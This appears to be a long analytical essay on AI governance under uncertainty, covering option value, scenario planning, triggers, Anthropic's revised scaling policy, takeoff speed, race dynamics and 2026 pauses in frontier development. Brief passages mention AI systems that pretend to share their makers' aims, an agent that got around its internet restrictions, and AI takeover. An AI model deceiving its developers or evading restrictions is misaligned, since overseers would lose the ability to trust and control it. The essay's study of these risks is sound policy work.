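Suppose a government is considering strict licences for AI models that could help design viruses. It thinks there is an even chance that such models are seriously dangerous, and it expects to know in a year. If they are dangerous, licensing them now would prevent $100 billion worth of harm. If they are harmless, it would cost $60 billion in lost medical research, and the law would be very hard to repeal. In billions of dollars, the choices in this invented example look like this:

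| Choice | If dangerous | If harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| License now | +100 | −60 | +20 |
| Never license | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then license only if dangerous | +80 | 0 | +40 |

Waiting gives up some protection if the models are dangerous, but avoids an expensive mistake if they are harmless. On average, waiting is worth $20 billion more than the best choice the government could make without using what it will learn. That difference is the *option value*, and it is the most the government should pay for the staff, tests and legal powers that let it wait and then act.

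Even if those cost $10 billion, waiting is still the best choice, but only if licensing a year late would still prevent more than $60 billion of harm and the government's testers would recognise a real danger at least three times out of four. If they would miss it more than a quarter of the time, the government should license at once, even though that may be a mistake.

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI regulation in general. They assume that transformative AI could well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that any technology with such military uses will end up under some government oversight. They also assume that a competent regulator takes years to build. Governments should therefore avoid strict rules for now and quickly acquire the ability to write and enforce good ones. Their main proposals are:

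- Companies would report sensitive safety information to a government office and publish the rest, and independent auditors would later check both.
- Employees could report a serious danger to the government without losing their jobs, even if their company had broken no law.
- Agencies would hire more technical experts than their present work requires, and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.
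- Regulators could update the definitions that decide which models a law covers.
- Governments would set security standards to stop rivals stealing model weights, and could require compliance from companies that want public contracts.

California's SB 1047 illustrates the case for flexible definitions. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base version had apparently cost less than $6 million, though that figure leaves out earlier experiments and so exaggerates the gap. Still, legislators would have needed a new bill to correct the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much sooner.

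The same reasoning can count against deregulation. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023) and so would probably have neither lifted it nor replaced the state laws with federal ones.

They are least convincing when they argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on keeping options open, and that even a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure many times over. Almost any harmless measure passes that test, so it doesn't help a minister decide which to adopt first. A rich state can borrow more money more easily than it can find more parliamentary time or more people who understand frontier AI.

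An option can also be lost when the government changes, even if keeping it open takes almost no effort. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. According to Winter and Bullock, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

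Winter and Bullock accept that most of these preparations would be redundant if AI progress stalled. That alone is a weak objection, since people don't regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down. A more practical problem is that legislators tend to cut the budget of an agency that has had nothing to do for five years.

An agency with new powers may also look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their proposals provide information and expertise, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the rest. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its critics. This limit is sensible, but it might exclude the powers a government needs most if AI becomes dangerous within weeks. And because of the Collingridge dilemma, too many businesses may already depend on a technology by the time an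 agency has clear evidence for restricting it.

### Choosing what works in many futures

The licensing example needed a probability of danger, and under deep uncertainty people can't agree on one. *Robust decision making*, a method developed largely at RAND, therefore starts from the available measures and asks when each would fail:

1. The parties list their goals, the measures they could take and the facts they are unsure about.
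2. Analysts simulate each measure in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for the conditions that make each measure fail.
4. They redesign the measures to remove the worst weaknesses, and test them again.
5. The parties compare the survivors, including what each would cost them in the futures where it is not the best choice.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends this kind of stress test for AI. Mengesha argues that planners who start from a forecast tend to get stuck if they disagree about it and become overconfident if they agree.

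An example with three futures shows what the method can do. Suppose a labour ministry has money for one programme, and analysts score each option from 0 to 100 in each future. The last column gives the largest gap, in any one future, between a programme's score and the best score in that future.

| Programme | AI plateaus | Steady rapid progress | Intelligence explosion | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
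| Ten-year retraining scheme | 80 | 40 | 5 | 65 |
| Emergency AI unit | 20 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Flexible income support and a small testing team | 65 | 65 | 50 | 20 |

Flexible income support is the best programme in only one future, but it scores close to the best in the others. The retraining scheme has a higher average score than income support only for people who think a plateau is more than 62.5% likely, and the emergency unit only for people who put an intelligence explosion above about 43%. Officials who hold neither view can agree on income support even if they disagree about nearly everything else, and those who do hold one know which probability to argue about. If AI does plateau, choosing income support will leave the ministry 15 points below what it could have scored.

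The scores are the weak point. A water company can simulate how a planned reservoir would handle a thousand droughts because engineers understand how reservoirs fill and empty. But nobody has a tested model of how an intelligence explosion would affect jobs, so people who disagree about the future will probably also disagree about the 50 and the 5 in the table.

Where simulation is impossible, planners can test a policy against written scenarios, which take fewer resources. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote five, based mainly on whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress slows to a plateau, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. CFG's *The future of AI* gives each scenario two endings. In "Plateau", the leading company makes a last, enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investment collapses, and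 cheap open models help spread useful AI widely. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, and a research collective removes the safeguards, which leads to a wave of automated hacking. A government that wants to encourage open models could use the two endings to work out what it would need in place before the second one began.

Scenarios also go out of date. CFG's plateau scenario has progress slowing and funding running out by late 2026, but Epoch AI's index of AI ability was still rising at about its usual rate in September. Someone using the scenario now should move the plateau to a later date rather than drop it, because dropping it would be the same mistake as planning for a single forecast.

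In March 2025 the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. They considered five scenarios for 2030, which differed in how capable AI had become, whether people could control it, and how many actors led the field. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, match each with possible responses:

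| Scenario | Possible response |
|---|---|
| AI stalls near its present level | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, short of AGI, in a vulnerable society | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Several controllable superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
| One controllable superintelligence | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
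| Uncontrollable superintelligence | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building it |

International cooperation appears in three of the five rows, but that does not make it 60% likely to be the right priority, because the organisers chose scenarios to reveal neglected risks, whether or not they were likely. The three rows also call for different agreements. Testing the responses for robustness would mean trying each one in every scenario. Stronger cyber defences would probably do well, since they help against ordinary criminals as well as hostile states. Promoting AI adoption would do worse. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that countries could decline if they adopt AI too slowly, and that adopting too much of it could gradually cause people to lose control of decisions.

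No set of scenarios covers every possibility. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that long-range predictions about national security would keep failing, and that the Pentagon should plan accordingly. He recommended shortening the time between choosing equipment and having it, delaying some decisions, buying more for the short term, preferring equipment with many uses, and supporting competing approaches. The B-52 bomber shows the value of adaptable equipment. Its designers meant it to carry nuclear bombs at high altitude, but the air force later used it for conventional bombing and launching cruise missiles.

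Flexibility of this kind costs more if nothing surprising happens. Suppose a ministry can lease an AI system for ten years at $10 million a year, or for two years at a time at $13 million a year. If it uses the system for all ten years, the short leases cost an extra $30 million. If something better makes the system useless after four years, they save $48 million. Short leases are cheaper if the system stays useful for six years or less, which seems more likely for AI software than for an office building.

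Narayanan and Kapoor propose planning for surprise by building *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They favour measures such as better cyber defences, incident reporting and technical expertise in government, which help whether AI develops quickly or slowly. They are wary of trying to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because society would then depend on those companies never failing.

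Another reason for resilience, according to Mengesha, is that even very reliable prevention eventually fails. If ten companies each had a 99% chance of avoiding a serious accident each year, and the accidents were independent, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one accident within ten years. But everyone benefits from resilience while particular companies and agencies have to pay for it, so he expects them to spend too little. Resilience also works only if enough of society survives to recover. Backups and spare capacity can get a hospital through a cyberattack, but they would be much less use against AI systems that people could no longer control.

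*Adaptive policy pathways*, a method developed for flood protection, helps planners decide when to move from one measure to the next. They start with a measure that works now and estimate the conditions under which it will stop working. Then they list possible replacements and map the sequences in which the measures could be used. Finally, they choose a sequence, note which early steps would rule out others, and set a warning sign for each change. The plan to protect London from Thames flooding works this way. It defers the choice of a major new barrier, and engineers monitor sea levels so that the decision can be made sooner if necessary.

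The warning has to come early enough to build the replacement. Suppose a tax authority relies on people to check software written by AI, a method that will stop working once AI can do 160-hour tasks. The replacement, an automated checking system, would take a year to build. If the task time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in that year, so the authority has to start building when the horizon reaches 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the authority can wait until about 49 hours. An authority that does not know which rate is right should start at 20 hours and accept that it may be nine months early.

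This works less well for AI than for rivers. Sea levels usually rise gradually, but a new AI model could make several measures on the map inadequate at once. Planners also have to be able to measure the changes they are planning for.

### Triggers

*Triggers* are events, fixed in advance, that start a response or a review. In a RAND report drafted mostly by large language models under the direction of human researchers, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several AI futures and say what would make them reconsider. Their two examples are AI completing multi-week software projects without human help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

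Different policies need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what a model can do, because a model that helps design a dangerous virus is a threat before anyone sells it. They would support research and computing infrastructure continuously, since stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for workers could wait until job losses appear, but only if legislators had already set up retraining places and unemployment insurance, which takes years.

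They also warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single one of these events greatly changed policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what crossing them means, and that the right response depends on circumstances.

The same history also supports the opposite conclusion. Governments may have done little when AI passed those milestones because nobody had agreed beforehand to do anything. If a trigger requires only reassessment, officials can easily satisfy it by holding a meeting. A compromise would be to specify who must decide, the deadline, and a temporary measure that takes effect if they can't agree. Officials could still choose another response, but they could no longer avoid the decision by doing nothing.

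These plans work only if people can tell whether the triggering event has happened. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could do tasks that take a person less than two working days, nearly two weeks or more than six weeks, depending on how cheating was scored. A government using RAND's first trigger could therefore have concluded that the model was far below the threshold, just below it or well past it.

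The second trigger has the same problem because "automating research" can mean several things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The first measure was already past 50%, while the second was only about halfway to that level. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work for the second estimate. If the share can rise that far in six months, a government that reviews it once a year could miss the whole transition.

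Sarma and colleagues recommend more frequent monitoring, but AI companies hold the best data on AI research, such as records of who or what wrote each piece of code. A company that shares this data may attract regulation that rivals avoid by keeping theirs private. Public records are easier to obtain. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's incidents monitor as a way to notice new threats early. The monitor can show that something has gone wrong in public, but it could miss an unreleased model doing most of a laboratory's research, because that need not cause an incident.

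Errors in the tests would matter even if companies shared everything. Suppose 5% of new models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects it 90% of the time but also flags 10% of harmless models. Only about a third of the alarms would then be real. If an alarm required two independent tests to agree, 81% of alarms would be real, but the pair would miss 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed.

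As a partial remedy, a government could order a review not only when a model's time horizon passes 40 hours, but also when evaluators can no longer show that it is below 40 hours. This would give developers a reason to help build better tests. But METR can't yet measure tasks that long reliably, so the rule would trigger many reviews, and each would have to be cheap.

### Promises made in advance

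An *if-then commitment* is an obligation that applies only once a specified condition is met. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards or stop. People can accept the same commitment even if they disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous, which is its appeal. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away can sign because he expects the obligation not to apply until then.

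Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set similar thresholds.

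In 2024, Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Policy more flexible but kept its central promise "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" (*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*).

Anthropic (2026) dropped the pledge to pause in Version 3.0, released on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for safety work and on regular reports in which the company assesses its models' risks.

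Anthropic gave several reasons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a collective action problem in which a company that pauses while its rivals continue loses ground, and the world may be no safer. They also describe a perverse incentive. Under the old policy, the company could be forced to stop if it declared that a model had reached a threshold, so it had a reason to find that the model had not. In its own review of the policy, as Zvi summarises it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic added that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous the models were, especially in biology, and that governments had acted very slowly.

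The review also listed successes. Anthropic had implemented its third level of safeguards, other companies had copied the idea, and California and New York had written parts of it into law. If-then commitments therefore changed what companies did, at least while the required safeguards were practical to implement.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had made commitments it could not later change, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

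A critic replied in the LessWrong discussion of the post that Anthropic's staff had created the impression. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he complained that Anthropic was pushing AI capabilities forward, they told him to hold it to this policy rather than to any vaguer promise. Zvi objects that the company will now decide for itself whether a model's benefits justify the risk, using arguments it finds reasonable.

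One of the two main reasons for the change was that Anthropic learned from experience how hard dangerous abilities are to measure, and a good plan should change in response to such a discovery. But the company could have responded by paying outsiders to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would also have weakened the perverse incentive. The other reason was competition, but Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, and its own warning about them shows that it had foreseen the problem. People most wanted the pledge to pause to protect them in a race, and it gives little protection there if it ends when rivals keep going.

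Revising a plan can mean breaking a promise. A planner who changes course after learning something has done well, but breaking a promise lets down the people who relied on it, even if the reason is good. Employees may have joined Anthropic because of the pledge, and legislators may have felt less need to act. They also can't easily tell whether a company changed its policy because of new evidence or because a pause had become expensive, since both are usually true by the time the question arises.

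A promise can allow for change if it states its conditions at the start. Anthropic could, for example, promise to pause whenever it is more than six months ahead, or whenever two named rivals agree to do the same. Outsiders would know what to rely on if someone other than Anthropic decided whether the condition was met. The company could also agree to give a year's notice before weakening any safeguard, so that it could still change its mind, but not as soon as the promise became hard to keep.

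Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file such plans. Each organization would state what it would do in a given scenario, what would make it act and what resources it had set aside. An authority would look for gaps and contradictions between the plans, and companies that didn't follow their plans could lose a bond. Organizations often hold back because they don't know how others will respond, so seeing each other's plans could make them more willing to act.

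The bond would have to be very large. If a six-month pause would cost a company $10 billion in lost sales, it would rather lose a $1 billion bond than pause. A company could also avoid the risk of losing the bond by filing a plan that is vague or commits it to very little. Mengesha expects firms to resist precise triggers because vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors.

A law that made all the companies pause under the same conditions would remove the fear that rivals would pull ahead, at least within the countries that passed it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their safety policies, but they don't set common conditions for pausing. A law that did would be harder to correct than a company's policy if its thresholds turned out to be wrong. Legislators could let a regulator update the tests as evidence changes about which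 models are dangerous. They could keep for themselves the power to remove the obligation to pause, so that companies could not exempt themselves.

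## How the pace of change interacts with other strategic questions

Planners need to know about more than the pace of change. For example, a company's pledge to pause does more good if the company has a long lead, and more still if foreign rivals would pause too. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, calls such facts *strategic parameters*, meaning features of the world that largely determine what kind of problem advanced AI poses. They include when transformative AI will arrive, who will build it, and what governments can do about it. Most of them affect how fast the world will change and how confusing it will be, and the speed and confusion affect them in turn.

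### How much time is left

Short timelines leave less time for slow work, such as negotiating a treaty or building a factory. Forethought's note on whether to plan mainly for short timelines compares the *leverage* of a given effort, meaning how much good it would do, if AI research became fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Effort can reduce the risk of *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from people, or it can improve the future if no takeover happens. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then uses AI to seize power anyway. So the two authors each estimated the chance of a very good future if there is no takeover:

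| Automated AI research by the end of | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both think arrival in 2035 would be best. They expect arrival in 2027 to bring a faster takeoff and a greater risk that a few people seize power. By 2045, they think China is more likely to lead, and that power is more likely to become extremely concentrated if it does. On these figures, reducing takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case would do as much good as reducing it by one point in the 2035 case. For someone who thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027, the reduction in the 2027 case would have to be about four points or more to do as much expected good.

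Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and officials have the most leverage if transformative AI arrives soon, because they can start work immediately. Funders probably have more leverage if it arrives around 2035, since new projects could hardly make good use of tens of billions of dollars within two years. Forethought tentatively favours focusing on arrival dates like 2045 for work on improving the future after takeover has been avoided.

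The numbers are weak. The authors' estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of nearly five, and the first author's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. They also admit that short timelines might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day.

A commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives a more practical reason to focus on early dates. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI arrives later, but thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI arrives sooner. That seems right for safety tests, but a foundation that spends all its money by 2027 couldn't fund work in 2035.

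### How fast the takeoff is

Suppose AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in two months, and a government needs six months to pass an emergency law. To have the law in force by the end of this takeoff, legislators would have to start work on it at least four months before the takeoff began. The takeoff might be extremely confusing, but most of the confusion would come after the government's last useful decision. If the takeoff lasted five years instead, officials would have to make decisions in a confusing world throughout, but they could correct their mistakes and get advice from AI.

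Advice to revise plans as the world changes therefore suits a slow takeoff best. If the takeoff may be fast, planners should rely more on safeguards that are already in place and need no new decisions.

Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if transformative AI arrives later. If improving AI is hard, transformative AI will take longer to arrive, and progress will take longer to speed up. AI will also probably automate software improvement, which has a fast feedback loop, before chip production, which has a slow one. So if software alone has not caused an explosion by 2045, a later one is more likely to depend on building factories.

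In an estimate published in November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR studied about eleven weeks of internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that much of the speed-up came from AI. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its research speed from AI. Both findings could be true if AI caused much of the doubling but not all of it.

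ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He also acknowledges that Anthropic redacted a lot, partly to keep rivals from learning how to go faster. So outsiders know the pace has roughly doubled but can't judge whether the same causes will double it again.

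### How many developers, and how far apart

Faster progress makes a lead of a given length more important. If some measure of ability doubles every four months, a developer that is six months ahead scores about 2.8 times as high as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead means scoring 64 times as high. Each developer then has more reason to fear coming second, and so to hurry and keep its results secret.

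A role-playing game called *Intelligence Rising* gives some idea of how people behave in such a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players represented the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covered about two years.

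Late surprises often changed the outcome of the games. Players who had neglected security could discover near the end that a rival had stolen their model or their research secrets. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. Losing those chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still dealing with misinformation while companies were automating jobs on a large scale.

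Games often went better when players paused before reaching AGI and used the time to check that their systems were safe. But in the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one party usually broke it. The facilitators almost always asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay for safety reasons, and no team did.

These results partly reflect the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and dice decided many outcomes. The facilitators who drew the lessons had also designed the game, and they filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so they may not have acted as Chinese leaders would. I would use the games to identify dangers to plan for, such as theft, and ignore how often each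 one occurred.

The game has a mixed record as a forecast. Its designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and by 2024 the game's pace had proved more accurate than their real forecasts. But they gave the main roles to large technology companies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups produced the best systems.

### Rivalry between states

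Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks uncertainty could push rival states towards cooperation. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he argues that no state can confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop, or who would win a war in which both sides used AI. He expects this uncertainty to last, so trying to win outright would remain extremely risky, while AI would make the gains from sharing very large.

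Drexler considers it unrealistic for governments to stop competing now, so he wants them to prepare detailed plans for a late change of course. By then, AI could help design defensive weapons, deploy them quickly, and verify that each side was keeping its promises.

The opposing argument is that uncertainty makes states afraid. A government that can't see into its rival's laboratories may assume the worst and speed up its own programme, or attack while it still can. An example shows when each argument holds. Suppose a state would be 100 units worse off if it lost the race, 40 if it fought a war, and 20 if it made an agreement that both sides kept. If the other side secretly broke the agreement, the other side would win the race and the state would again be 100 units worse off.

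If each state has a 50% chance of losing the race, its average loss from racing is 50, so it would rather go to war. An agreement is better than racing or war if the chance of cheating is below 25%. So uncertainty about who will win makes racing unattractive, as Drexler says, but whether states choose an agreement or war depends on how likely cheating is.

If the leader's chance of losing falls to 10%, its expected loss from racing is only 10, and it no longer wants the agreement. Its rival now has a 90% chance of losing and so has even more reason to attack. Drexler similarly warns in a footnote that if one power became confident of winning, its adversary might strike first.

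His plan therefore depends on verification becoming good enough before either side is confident. Discouragingly, negotiations held under time pressure near the end of the simulation games usually failed to satisfy both governments. Drexler's proposal to prepare plans and hold informal talks years ahead is a reasonable answer, but nobody has tested it.

### How hard alignment is

*Alignment* means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. How hard this is affects which overall strategy makes sense. Discussions of AI governance often contrast three:

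- **Cooperative development:** national and international rules require safety tests, and careful developers build AI that helps protect everyone else.
- **Strategic advantage:** the United States and its allies race to build aligned AI first, probably through a government-led project.
- **Global moratorium:** governments jointly stop development above a certain level of ability until safety research catches up.

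One way of matching them to circumstances is:

| Alignment | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderately hard | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with much stricter oversight | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

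If little time is left, cooperation may come too late. If alignment is very hard, winning a race doesn't help, because the winner can't control what it has built. Given more than twenty years, researchers might solve alignment even if it is very hard. The table applies only if all three strategies are possible and the reader has no other reason to prefer one. Someone who expects a government-led race to cause a war should give that strategy less weight throughout the table.

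A government could easily misjudge which row it is in, because an AI system that only pretends to share its makers' aims makes a hard problem look easy. With under five years left, that mistake could lead a government to race when it should have supported a moratorium. An uncertain government has some reason to start with cooperative development, since it can later switch to racing or a moratorium. A government that starts by racing will find it much harder to go back, because rivals will have stopped trusting it. But a government that waits too long to choose may no longer have time to negotiate a moratorium.

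The pace of progress also affects how hard alignment is. Forethought notes that the most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones and help train them. These safeguards work less well if each new system is far ahead of the last. On the other hand, today's models may be unusually easy to align because they learn a great deal about human values from human writing. If AI arrives later, it may be a kind that is harder to align.

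| Variable | How it affects speed and confusion | How they affect it | How firm the reasoning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Short ones leave less time to prepare and probably mean a faster takeoff | Faster progress makes timelines shorter | Firm on preparation, weak on where effort counts most |
| Takeoff speed | A slow takeoff spreads confusion over years of decisions | Confusion delays any attempt to slow it | Firm, but nobody knows how fast takeoff will be |
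| Developers and leads | Close rivals hurry and keep secrets | Speed makes a given lead matter more | Firm arithmetic, weak evidence on behaviour |
| Rivalry between states | Fear speeds up AI programmes | Uncertainty can favour an agreement or an attack | Weak, because it depends on verification |
| Alignment difficulty | Deceptive systems make the danger hard to judge | Speed weakens some safeguards | Moderate |

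### The 2026 campaign to slow down

The pace of change is also partly a choice. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, because they move so slowly. In July an open letter asked for government support for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines this as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a stated level of ability. It suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better than waiting for an international agreement.

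On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to accept independent evaluators inside his company too.

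Developers had already begun to pause some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though the companies had no formal agreement. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions new OpenAI releases in November, so the interruption was fairly short.

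UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November. Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the pause if its security had not improved enough by January.

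Amodei also proposed five principles for federal law, because he thinks voluntary measures won't bind everyone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists one of them as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better successors without people. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, described four versions of a pause, from a voluntary one under public pressure to one required by law. Anthropic's six weeks resemble the voluntary version, while Amodei is asking for something closer to the legal one.

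Donald Trump opposes slowing down AI development. The Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and Chan and Huamani report that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a costly race to build the biggest model may no longer be the best sales pitch. METR's figures also give reason for doubt. Its review, which ran from mid-August to late October, found Anthropic speeding up while the company's chief executive called for a slowdown. But a company can have selfish reasons for supporting a policy that is good for everyone else,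 and a company that fears its rivals may sincerely want a law that slows every company, including itself.

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, argues that the United States can probably slow down safely because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The main danger Parrack sees is several setbacks at once, such as slowing down just as chip export controls fail.

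In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of the disagreement about pausing AI is about how fast it would improve without intervention. People who expect slow progress see little reason to accept the downsides of a pause, while those who expect an intelligence explosion think a few extra months could be extremely valuable. Better measurements of AI progress could settle part of the argument, though people would still disagree about how dangerous a given level of AI is.

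### Three ways to a slower peak

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse look for ways to slow the fastest part of an intelligence explosion. One is for a leading country or alliance to get far enough ahead that it can slow down at that point without losing its lead. Rivals might accept this if the leader credibly promised to share power and benefits afterwards. But trying to build such a lead could start the race it was meant to prevent.

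Another way to slow AI development is to pass regulations that are worth having anyway, such as compulsory safety tests before release. But these would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they could help countries without such rules.

A surprising proposal is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. Suppose better software could still double AI's ability ten times, or about a thousandfold, before a shortage of chips stopped progress. If human researchers complete four of those doublings before AI takes over the research, only six remain, and the explosion multiplies ability by 64 instead of about 1,000. People would also have longer to use good AI advice before the hardest decisions.

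This depends on how much room for improvement is left, which nobody knows. If forty doublings remained, using up four would make little difference. Starting early also leaves fewer years for slow preparations such as treaties. And any company that wants to go faster can use the argument as an excuse.

It also seems to conflict with Forethought's view that a later arrival would mean a slower takeoff. But that view is mainly about what we could infer from a late arrival. If AI took until 2045 because progress was slow, that would suggest it is hard to improve, but deliberately delaying research until then would not make it any harder. Meanwhile, companies could keep building data centres. If computing power for running models grew 2.5-fold a year, developers would have about six times as much after a two-year halt that covered only research. Progress could then be faster than if they had never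 stopped. A pause that also limited chips would avoid this, but governments would find it harder to agree on.

### Whether a pause restores foresight

A short pause in AI development mostly postpones the confusion that rapid progress causes. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a six-week pause delays an increase of about 27%. Once development resumes at the old rate, forecasts become outdated as quickly as before. Six weeks may be enough to secure a computing cluster, but even the EU's fast-tracked amendment to its AI Act took eight months.

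Permanently reducing the rate of new questions would do more than pausing them temporarily. The parliamentary committee that can settle ten questions a year but receives twelve could clear a backlog of ten if no new questions arrived for a year, but the backlog would be back to ten five years later. If the rate fell permanently to six questions a year, the average question would take only about three months, by the same queueing formula as before.

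A longer pause could still improve foresight if people used it to study the AI they already have. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most firms are far from exhausting what existing AI can do. It cites research finding that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. During a pause, managers could find out what current systems are good for, officials could see which jobs those systems affect, and evaluators could develop better tests before the next models arrived.

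But the world would keep changing while they did this, as firms reorganised around AI and existing models produced surprises. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model could not have prevented this, because the model that helped with the proof already existed.

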